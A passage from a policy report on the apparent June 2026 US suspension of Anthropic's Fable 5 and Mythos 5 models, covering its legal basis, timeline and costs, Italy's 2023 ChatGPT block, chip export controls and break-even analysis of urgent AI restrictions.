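Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was section 744.22 of the export rules, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry, but they knew of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in the world.

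The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 export law. It requires the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does.

The same section calls for some weighing of costs and benefits, which is otherwise not required for export controls. Subsection (a), in FindLaw's text of the statute, sets up a process for several agencies to identify the technologies to control. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would stop its spread. The process must also include a period for public comment. It covers whether a control would work and some of the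 harm it could cause, but it isn't a full cost-benefit analysis because it leaves out users' losses.

The statute imposes these duties when agencies identify a technology and does not repeat them for interim controls. But subsection (b)(1) authorises controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". On a plain reading, the agencies must weigh the effects and take comments before they list a technology, and only then can the department restrict it quickly by letter. They could not have completed those steps for Fable 5 specifically in three days. The government might answer that it had already identified a broader category that includes such models, or that interim controls would be useless if public comment had to come first. The second argument is weak because the wording on interim controls concerns how the department may impose a control, not which technologies it may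 cover.

Another part of the section directs the department to consider restricted countries and the likely uses and users of a technology when choosing the level of control. A worldwide licence requirement does not distinguish between countries.

One of the government's two grounds, the military-intelligence regulation, needs no public comment but applies to particular countries. The other, Section 4817, could support a worldwide control, but only on technology that has been through the identification process.

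Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though users never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's lawyers point to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. They also cite a pending bill that would give the department power over remote access. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the Harvard essay, that argument is a stretch because, under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology is not a release of it. However, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare before the letter became public, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework.

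Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's claims that the order exceeded the 2018 law and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from control. The Harvard essay says the export regulations lack that protection, but section 4817(b)(4) itself bans controls on anything the sanctions provision covers. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a ruling was no longer urgent.

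### Who assessed the risk?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter.

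Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Jassy's warning had prompted the order. Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's responsibility.

His answer leaves the timing unclear. Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday, so officials probably had about a day to study the bypass itself. CAISI may have relied on earlier work, since Anthropic says the government tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Kessler described only an evaluation of risk and gave no sign that anyone had estimated the harm to users or compared the order with a narrower one.

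Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had requested this information on 18 June, in a letter that put twelve questions to Lutnick and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and know who had prepared them. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. With those answers, an outsider could have estimated the baseline and checked the alternatives.

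### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the order, and daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

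On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, the company promised to look for and address security problems, report malicious use to the government, and work on standards for later models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

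| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted, still off | Licence requirement lifted, approved US organisations only |
| 1 July | Open to the public again | Approved US organisations only |

Accounts differ on what stayed restricted because the legal controls ended before access was fully restored. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls on both models had ended. It also said that Mythos 5 was back only for a set of US organisations, and that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. Slaughter and May's description of continuing limits on foreign organisations is therefore right about access, although no licence requirement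 remained. Anthropic had always kept Mythos 5 to a small group, but the government now had a say in who belonged to it.

The government and Anthropic eventually used all three restrictions from the invented case at the start of this report: a suspension, access for approved users, and a better filter. They started with the suspension, the most disruptive of the three. The other two took some preparation, since officials had to approve a list of organisations and Anthropic had to train a new classifier. But Mythos 5's users were already a small, selected group on 12 June, so the government could perhaps have approved many of them within days. One obstacle was that officials thought some partners were too close to China, according to Semafor, which mentions a South Korean telecommunications company.

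### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, showed its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government before releasing it. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to press reports cited in *The Law of Stop*.

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and warned that it "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

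There is no sign that OpenAI received a formal order, but it decided to delay GPT-5.6 while its rival's best public model was offline. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the voluntary process. The June order may therefore be partly responsible for the cost of the GPT-5.6 delay. The delay probably cost less per day than a shutdown, because nobody had yet built products on GPT-5.6.

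### What the suspension cost

The only measured estimate of how much the suspension hurt users covers programmers. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. She compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. For each group, she measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that projects accepted within seven days.

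The developers' acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. Developers did not slow down during the suspension. They each opened about five pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the launch, or roughly 95 over the 19 days before access returned. An effect of 1.4 points would mean that each developer lost about one timely acceptance, and the upper end of the interval would mean about four.

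Most of these developers switched to Opus 4.8, the next best model. Before the suspension, 82 percent of their Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During it, under 1 percent did, and 75 percent named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 27 percent named it. The developers may not have missed it much, but Anthropic had also capped its use on subscription plans and begun charging extra after 7 July, and the new classifier interrupted more coding work.

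Hua's measure misses much of what a better model might offer. Projects accepted over 90 percent of these developers' pull requests before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code also merged it in 95 percent of cases, and in 90 percent nobody else had approved it. The acceptance rate therefore shows whether developers were willing to use their own code, not how good it was or how long it took to write. Hua's result is good evidence that the suspension did not stop ordinary programming, but it can't show the effect on hospitals, scientists or security teams.

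Only assertions are available for those groups. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but Nolan reports no figures from him. Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding software flaws for at least two weeks, and those outside the approved list lost it for longer. Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired as a result. This may be the most important gap in the evidence, because leaving flaws unrepaired is a risk of the suspension itself, in the same field as the danger the government feared.

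The evidence on business losses is also thin. Legion said in its complaint that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. But a plaintiff has an interest in claiming harm, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. NDTV Profit called the shutdown "commercially costly" without giving a figure. Anthropic certainly lost less revenue than Fable 5 normally brought in, because many customers moved to another of its models. Companies also had to find every system that used the two models and identify which employees were foreign nationals. Some of that work will be useful if the government restricts another model.

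Anthropic could keep developing successors during the nineteen days its models were off sale, so the suspension need not have given Chinese developers time to catch up, as critics argued it did. The loss of trust is a stronger objection. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of the consequences for Australia, describes the order as a withdrawal that the provider cannot fix. If allied governments buy less capable models that Washington can't switch off, the harm will last far longer than the suspension, but it will take years to measure.

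Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the suspension could also harm safety, because AI companies might be less open with the government if sharing information could lead to a shutdown. Early signs point the other way, since Anthropic and OpenAI both gave officials more access afterwards. But they may have done so under pressure, and outsiders can't see what a company decides not to report.

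### What the suspension achieved

The clearest gain is Anthropic's new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scale rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

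The classifier's value depends on whose account of the bypass is correct. If the government was right, Anthropic closed a route to dangerous abilities. If Anthropic was right, the classifier blocks routine defensive work that many other models will do, and it has the lasting drawback, as Anthropic admits, of stopping more harmless coding requests than before.

The suspension also may not have been necessary for these changes. Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was running, as developers often do with safeguards. Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem is the best argument that only an order would have worked. But Anthropic says it moved quickly to address the bypass even though it thought the danger was small. The order did more to bring about the extra commitments, since Lutnick tied them to its removal, but some extend testing arrangements Anthropic already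 had with the government.

The main benefit the government sought was preventing attacks during those weeks. No public evidence shows that anyone used the bypass to cause harm before 12 June, or that the suspension stopped anyone from doing so. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so the lack of evidence does not prove there was no danger.

### Has anyone reviewed the episode officially?

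No government body appears to have published a review of the order. Kessler's testimony is the fullest official explanation, and it covers how the department made the decision but not its effects. Section 4817 requires the Commerce Department to report to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days on the results of actions under that section. Because Lutnick cited the section in his letter, a report covering the order should reach Congress by 9 December 2026, though the statute does not require the department to publish it.

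A reviewer would need CAISI's test results from before and after the order, Amazon's report, and Anthropic's records of how people used Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June. These usage records could show whether anyone besides Amazon had found the bypass, but they may no longer exist. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so unless it kept the records longer, the last ones from before the shutdown would have expired around 12 July.

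## What costs and harms have urgent AI restrictions caused?

Economists have measured the costs of very few urgent AI restrictions. Apart from Hua's study of programmers during the June 2026 suspension, most figures come from Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 and from American controls on chip exports. These figures cover lost output, share value and sales, and none includes the harm that a restriction prevented.

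### How researchers measure the cost of a ban

When one country suddenly bans an AI tool, researchers can compare people who lost it with similar people abroad who kept it, which is close to an experiment. Suppose 24 percent of Italian programmers publish some code on an ordinary day, but the daily share falls to 21 percent in the week after a ban. The ban may have caused the drop, but so may an approaching holiday. If the French share fell from 25 to 24 percent in the same week, a researcher would attribute one point of the Italian drop to whatever affected both countries and the other two points to the ban. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

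The estimate is correct only if the Italians and the French would have followed the same path without the ban. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the ban, and they can repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened. They also need a comparison group that kept access to the tool. In June 2026 everyone lost access, so Hua had to compare people who had been using different models. The lack of a comparison group makes the broadest restrictions, which can do the most harm, the hardest to study.

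Researchers can use an event study for companies listed on a stock exchange. They estimate how much a company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news. If the market falls by 1 percent and a company that normally moves with it falls by 3 percent, the "abnormal return" is minus 2 percent. Researchers can make this estimate within days because share prices reflect the future earnings investors expect. But investors can be wrong, other news may arrive on the same day, and households and unlisted firms have no share price.

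Neither method can show whether a ban prevented a rare disaster. If a ban reduced a common harm, such as everyday fraud, researchers could compare fraud rates in the two countries. But a rare attack would probably be missing from both countries' figures, whether or not the ban had prevented one.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. He used an urgent procedure that let him act alone, and the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). ChatGPT can't answer questions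 without processing what users type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy.

The authority gave four reasons for the block, all based on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. On 11 April, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do about each before the block could end.

| Reason for the order | Condition for ending the block |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data | Publish a notice and show it to users in Italy |
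| It had no proper legal basis for training on personal data | Stop relying on a contract with users, choose consent or "legitimate interest" instead, and let people object |
| ChatGPT gave false information about people | Offer a way to correct personal data, or to delete it if correction is impossible |
| It did not check users' ages | Ask users their age and turn away those who say they are under 18 |

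OpenAI had until 30 April to meet these conditions. Two further duties could wait until the service resumed. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and by 31 May it had to submit a plan for verifying ages properly, to start by the end of September. The Garante explained in its press release *ChatGPT* (2023) that the urgency would end once OpenAI met the main conditions.

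ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The conditions for its return removed less danger than the reasons for the order might suggest. A child could get past the age check by lying, and the authority let OpenAI choose a new legal basis, reserving the right to investigate that choice later. But people gained a notice and a way to object, neither of which they had in March. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data. Italians went without the service for four weeks, and people in countries that had never blocked it received some of the benefit.

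The April order does not estimate what users lost because of the block. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini complained that young people, companies and start-ups were losing a work tool, but he gave no figure. It is unclear whether the authority needed a block to get these changes. OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, which suggests the pressure worked, but an order with a deadline and a threatened fine might have worked too.

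The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*). Its grounds included the missing legal basis, the lack of age checks, and OpenAI's failure to notify the regulator of the March 2023 data breach and to run the information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The Court of Rome annulled the decision because it held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. This was the first of OpenAI's ten objections and the only one the judges considered, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The judges did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law in 2023, and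 the block itself was not before them, so the annulment is not evidence that the block was unjustified. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

### What the block did to programmers

GitHub, the code-sharing site, records public work on software as it happens, so researchers could study Italy's block on ChatGPT while it was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

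That figure counts only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only those by users who named a company or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4 percent of such users published a release on a given day, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. About 960 of the Italians had named an organisation, so the loss comes to roughly 23 releases over two days (95 percent confidence interval about 4 to 42). These users' total activity on GitHub did not clearly change, and users without an organisation showed no effect.

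Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting round the block. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. The number of Italians using Tor bridges rose by about 10 percent over the week. Tor is a network that hides where its users are, and bridges are unlisted entry points to it that are harder for websites to block. The two economists think programmers lost time setting up these tools, which would explain why releases recovered so soon, but they did not observe individual programmers doing this.

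A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and examined four working days on each side of the block. It found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced Italian programmers did more without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing any code on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23 percent, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and other tasks that a project tracks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2 percent, though this result is only weakly significant.

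One explanation is that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. Their gain shrank after the second day, perhaps because they started using ChatGPT again.

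The 2023 estimate of a 50 percent drop should therefore not be used to measure what Italian programmers lost. Its authors have since replaced it with newer results, which suggest that the block hardly affected total output and may have helped some people for a few days. Even the newer results measure only the loss of one tool, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the block.

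### What the block did to companies and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected Italian share prices. They ranked firms by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched them with firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the block, shares in the more exposed Italian firms did about 9 percent worse than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms were hit hardest.

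The 9 percent figure is a gap between two groups of firms, so it doesn't measure a loss to Italy as a whole. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market. They warn that this result is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the market would have moved without the block. They also suggest that large listed companies may have gained a little from the block because it held back small private rivals.

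The figure is also far too large to represent four weeks of lost work. A company whose shares sell for 15 times its yearly profit would lose less than 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have expected the damage to last for years, or they were reacting to something other than the block. The exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues attribute this to lingering doubts about Italian regulation, but an unrelated decline in those firms would look much the same.

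Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people doing the same job. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian company, so the company's fortunes can't explain the difference. The later journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, adds that Italian analysts used less AI during the block, according to software that detects AI-written text. The working paper also found that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, which makes trading more expensive.

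### Why the Italian studies disagree

These studies measured software released in two days, code written in four, and investors' expectations for the next decade, and a block could affect each differently. They also studied different people. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many programmers who write open-source code are self-employed or work for small firms, and could use a VPN freely. Employees of listed companies often can't, because their employers' security rules forbid it, so a block may do most of its damage in the organisations that obey it most carefully.

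In 2023, ChatGPT was good at summarising documents, a large part of an analyst's work, but much less reliable at writing code. A ban would therefore probably slow analysts but do little harm to programmers, and it might even help those who trusted the tool too much.

All of this concerns the models of 2023, which most people had used for four months at most. Current models write far better code, and many companies have built them into automatic systems, so a similar block today could do more harm. It could also do less if users had a good substitute.

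### What controls on chip exports have cost

The US government has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, often with little notice. The broadest estimate of what American companies lose from controls of this kind comes from a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. They looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers the government had added to its export-control lists. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. The suppliers then borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people.

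The study covers controls on many technologies, so AI rules account for only part of the $130 billion. Suppliers also stopped selling to Chinese customers that the government had not restricted, probably because they feared that it soon would. A regulator could easily miss this cost. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries.

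Nvidia's accounts show more precisely what a single decision cost. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits and had large stocks on hand or on order. It took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for chips and components it no longer expected to sell, and reported that it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion worth of H20s. Its smaller rival AMD took a charge of about $800 million over a similar restriction.

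Adding Nvidia's two figures would count some chips twice, once at their production cost and once at their selling price. The loss also shrank as Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. The government changed course on the H20 within months. But a company that designs a product to fit a rule, and then loses the market when the rule changes, will be slower to do so again, a harm that accounting charges don't include.

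### Does the Commerce Department measure these effects?

Congress stated in the 2018 export law that the government must evaluate "on an ongoing basis" how export controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness, and must use the results when it imposes new controls. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published an estimate of how much the chip rules have cost American companies overall, or how far they have slowed China's AI developers.

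GAO's December 2024 review of the chip rules mainly examined how the Commerce Department had carried them out and how companies were handling compliance. GAO's 2019 report on economic sanctions looked more directly at effects. It found that the Commerce, State and Treasury departments had studied how particular sanctions affected their targets, but had not assessed whether sanctions achieved the government's wider aims. Officials told GAO that it was hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of other events, and that the aims kept changing.

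Those difficulties are real and apply to AI controls too, but they make it hard to measure benefits, not costs. The department could ask licence applicants to report lost sales and cancelled contracts, and publish the totals without naming companies.

### Defenders lose tools

Restricting a model because attackers might use it also takes it away from people who repair software. The effect of the June 2026 suspension on such work is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where Kreitmeir and Raschky looked separately at people who contribute to shared software packages, on which many other programs depend. During the block, the Italians' chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by 1.5 percentage points from an average of 2.7 percent. That would be a large drop, but the result is only weakly significant, and most issues are unrelated to security.

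The harm from security teams losing an AI tool depends on whether attackers lose it too. An Italian criminal could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, while a bank's security team had to follow the bank's rules. A complete shutdown like the one in June 2026 cuts off both attackers and defenders from the model, although attackers may have other models to use.

### Users move to less guarded models

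People who lose one AI system may switch to another with weaker safeguards. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. The evidence so far doesn't show much switching of this kind. Most of the programmers Hua followed in 2026 switched to an older model from the same company, and many Italians in 2023 seem to have looked for ways back to ChatGPT itself. But anyone who kept using a VPN could miss ChatGPT's new notice and age check, because OpenAI only had to show them to people connecting from Italy.

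Stronger evidence comes from a study by David Lang and colleagues (2025) of American states that began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Google searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent. AI users might behave differently, since a model with fewer safeguards may also be less capable. A would-be attacker who has to switch to a weaker model is less dangerous than before, even if that model has no safeguards. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how many people switched and what the substitute can do.

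### Rivals abroad gain

Customers who can't rely on American technology have a reason to buy from other countries or invest in their own. In their New York Fed study, Crosignani and colleagues point to evidence that China did both in response to export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He has an interest in looser controls, and China had been trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022.

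There is also evidence that the ban on advanced chips has hindered Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban was its main problem, not a shortage of money. A control can slow a rival country's AI developers for several years and still help its chip makers in the long run. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter, which market shares don't measure.

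Restrictions on models may also push allies away. Forecast International advised foreign defence organisations that depend on American models to account for the risk of losing access. It also noted that replacing one model with another in daily work is messy for companies, which may discourage some from leaving and others from buying at all.

### Companies disclose fewer flaws

Companies have a reason to keep quiet about flaws if reporting one can get a product banned, as Ben Murphy warned after the June 2026 suspension. OpenAI publicly described its data breach on 24 March 2023, and the Italian order followed six days later. So far there is no evidence that AI companies have become more secretive as a result.

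Export controls on hacking tools have discouraged the disclosure of security flaws at least once. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to cover software for breaking into computers. Two years later, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in Tokyo at which it had paid researchers to reveal flaws in mobile phones, because it found Japan's version of the rules too complicated. In 2017 the member countries added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks.

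Regulators can encourage reporting by punishing silence or by protecting people who report. The Italian authority tried punishment when it included the unreported breach in its fine. In American aviation, pilots have been protected since 1976 by a system that lets them send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The reports go to NASA because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator, which could punish them.

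### Private losses and social losses

Defenders of urgent restrictions can fairly object that most of these figures measure losses to particular companies rather than to society. Another chip maker may gain a sale that Nvidia loses. When a programmer publishes a release three days late, users lose only three days of its use. The 9 percent gap between Italian firms may partly reflect business that moved from one group to the other. Adding up such losses will therefore overstate the social cost.

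Companies' losses can also understate the losses to society. When people who used ChatGPT for free lost access to it, their loss didn't appear in any company's accounts. The same is true of the harm to a student who fell behind or a patient whose doctor missed something. Companies' losses are therefore a poor guide to social losses, because they can be too low as well as too high.

A more serious objection is that none of these figures includes any harm the restrictions prevented. The GitHub studies did not measure whether the block protected Italians' privacy, and Nvidia's charge does not include what the Chinese military might have done with the chips. Using such a figure as proof that a restriction was a mistake assumes that the restriction had no benefit. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude more modestly that policymakers should consider the economic costs before they impose a ban.

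Researchers have also barely studied the harm caused by restricting too late. ChatGPT ran for four months before Italy acted, and no economist appears to have estimated what its false statements about people and its lack of notices and age checks cost the public in that time. The losses from a ban are easier to measure because it starts on a known date and its effects appear in GitHub and stock exchange records. Harm from an unrestricted system usually builds up slowly, among people who may never learn what caused it. Because researchers have so far studied the losses that are easiest to measure, restrictions look worse than they would if both kinds were equally visible.

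## How can the risk of a catastrophe be weighed against the cost of a restriction?

Economists can estimate some of what a restriction costs, but they can rarely say how likely the feared disaster was. The break-even probability partly avoids this problem, because an official only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below it.

### The break-even probability

In the invented case of the suspended model, that number was one in six. To find it for any restriction, let C be the restriction's cost, H the harm the disaster would do, and f the share of that harm the restriction would prevent. If the disaster has a probability p without the restriction, the restriction avoids an expected loss of p × f × H. Setting this equal to C gives the break-even probability p*:

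p* = C / (f × H)

Suppose that suspending an AI model for a month costs its users $0.5 billion, and that an attack using the model would do $50 billion of harm. Attackers have other tools, so the suspension would prevent only a fifth of the harm. Then f × H is $10 billion, and p* is 5 percent. If people can easily move to equally risky models, f might be only 0.05, which would raise p* to 20 percent. With the same harm and cost, an attack would then have to be four times as likely to justify the suspension.

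C should include any harm the restriction causes, such as software flaws that defenders fail to repair. If a narrower measure is available, C and f should cover only what the suspension adds beyond that measure, as in the earlier comparison with verified access.

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when agencies can't quantify an important benefit. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack.

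The formula is easy to misuse because the break-even probability, p*, falls as the estimated harm, H, rises. If someone claims that the attack would do $5 trillion of harm, p* in the first example drops from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented attack is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, so the calculation no longer helps the official decide.

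### Suspending a model to learn more

A temporary restriction can also give investigators time to find out how dangerous a model is. Suppose a newly discovered flaw is serious with probability p, and a serious flaw will do $20 billion of harm if the model stays in use. Withdrawing the model permanently costs $5 billion whether the flaw is serious or not. A suspension costs $0.5 billion and shows whether the flaw is serious, after which the official either restores the model or withdraws it permanently.

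If p is the probability that the flaw is serious, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 20p for leaving the model up, 5 for withdrawing it permanently, and 0.5 + 5p for suspending it. When p is 10 percent, these costs are $2 billion, $5 billion and $1 billion. Suspension costs the least when p is between about 3.3 and 90 percent. An official who considered only leaving the model up or withdrawing it would leave it up until p reached 25 percent and then withdraw it.

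The suspension is worth its cost only if someone investigates. Otherwise it costs $0.5 billion and leaves the official with the same choice and the same information. At a 10 percent chance, the expected cost is then $2.5 billion, which is worse than never suspending the model. Investigators need at least a one-in-three chance of settling the question for the suspension to beat leaving the model alone.

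It may also be possible to investigate while the model stays available. Users then lose access only if the flaw proves serious, but some of the harm may happen before the investigation ends. The table gives the expected cost of each option, assuming the investigation costs very little.

| Option (expected cost in $ billion) | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model up | 0.40 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 19.00 |
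| Withdraw it permanently | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Suspend it and investigate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| Investigate with the model up, if 5% of the harm comes during the investigation | 0.12 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 5.70 |
| Investigate with the model up, if 50% of the harm comes during the investigation | 0.30 | 1.50 | 9.00 | 14.25 |

If the chance of harm is 10 percent, suspending a model is better than investigating it while it stays available only if more than a quarter of the harm would come during the investigation. Officials who suspend a model therefore need some reason to think the harm would come quickly. In the June 2026 case, testers learned more about Fable 5 while it was suspended, but the government has not said how much harm it expected in those weeks. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the government should have left the model available while the testers worked.

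### When the harm has no clear limit

These calculations assume that someone can put a number on the harm. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers the expected harm has no natural limit. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, which adds $100 million to the expected loss. If each doubling in size makes a disaster a quarter as likely, a $20 billion disaster adds $50 million, a $40 billion disaster adds $25 million, and the total never passes $200 million. If each doubling in size makes a disaster half as likely, every doubling adds another $100 million and the total grows without limit. The more slowly the chances fall as disasters get larger, the "fatter" the tail of the distribution.

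Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gave a reason to expect fat tails. Scientists have only limited data, with very few extreme outcomes, from which to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. When Weitzman included this uncertainty in his model, the probability of a disaster fell slowly as its size grew.

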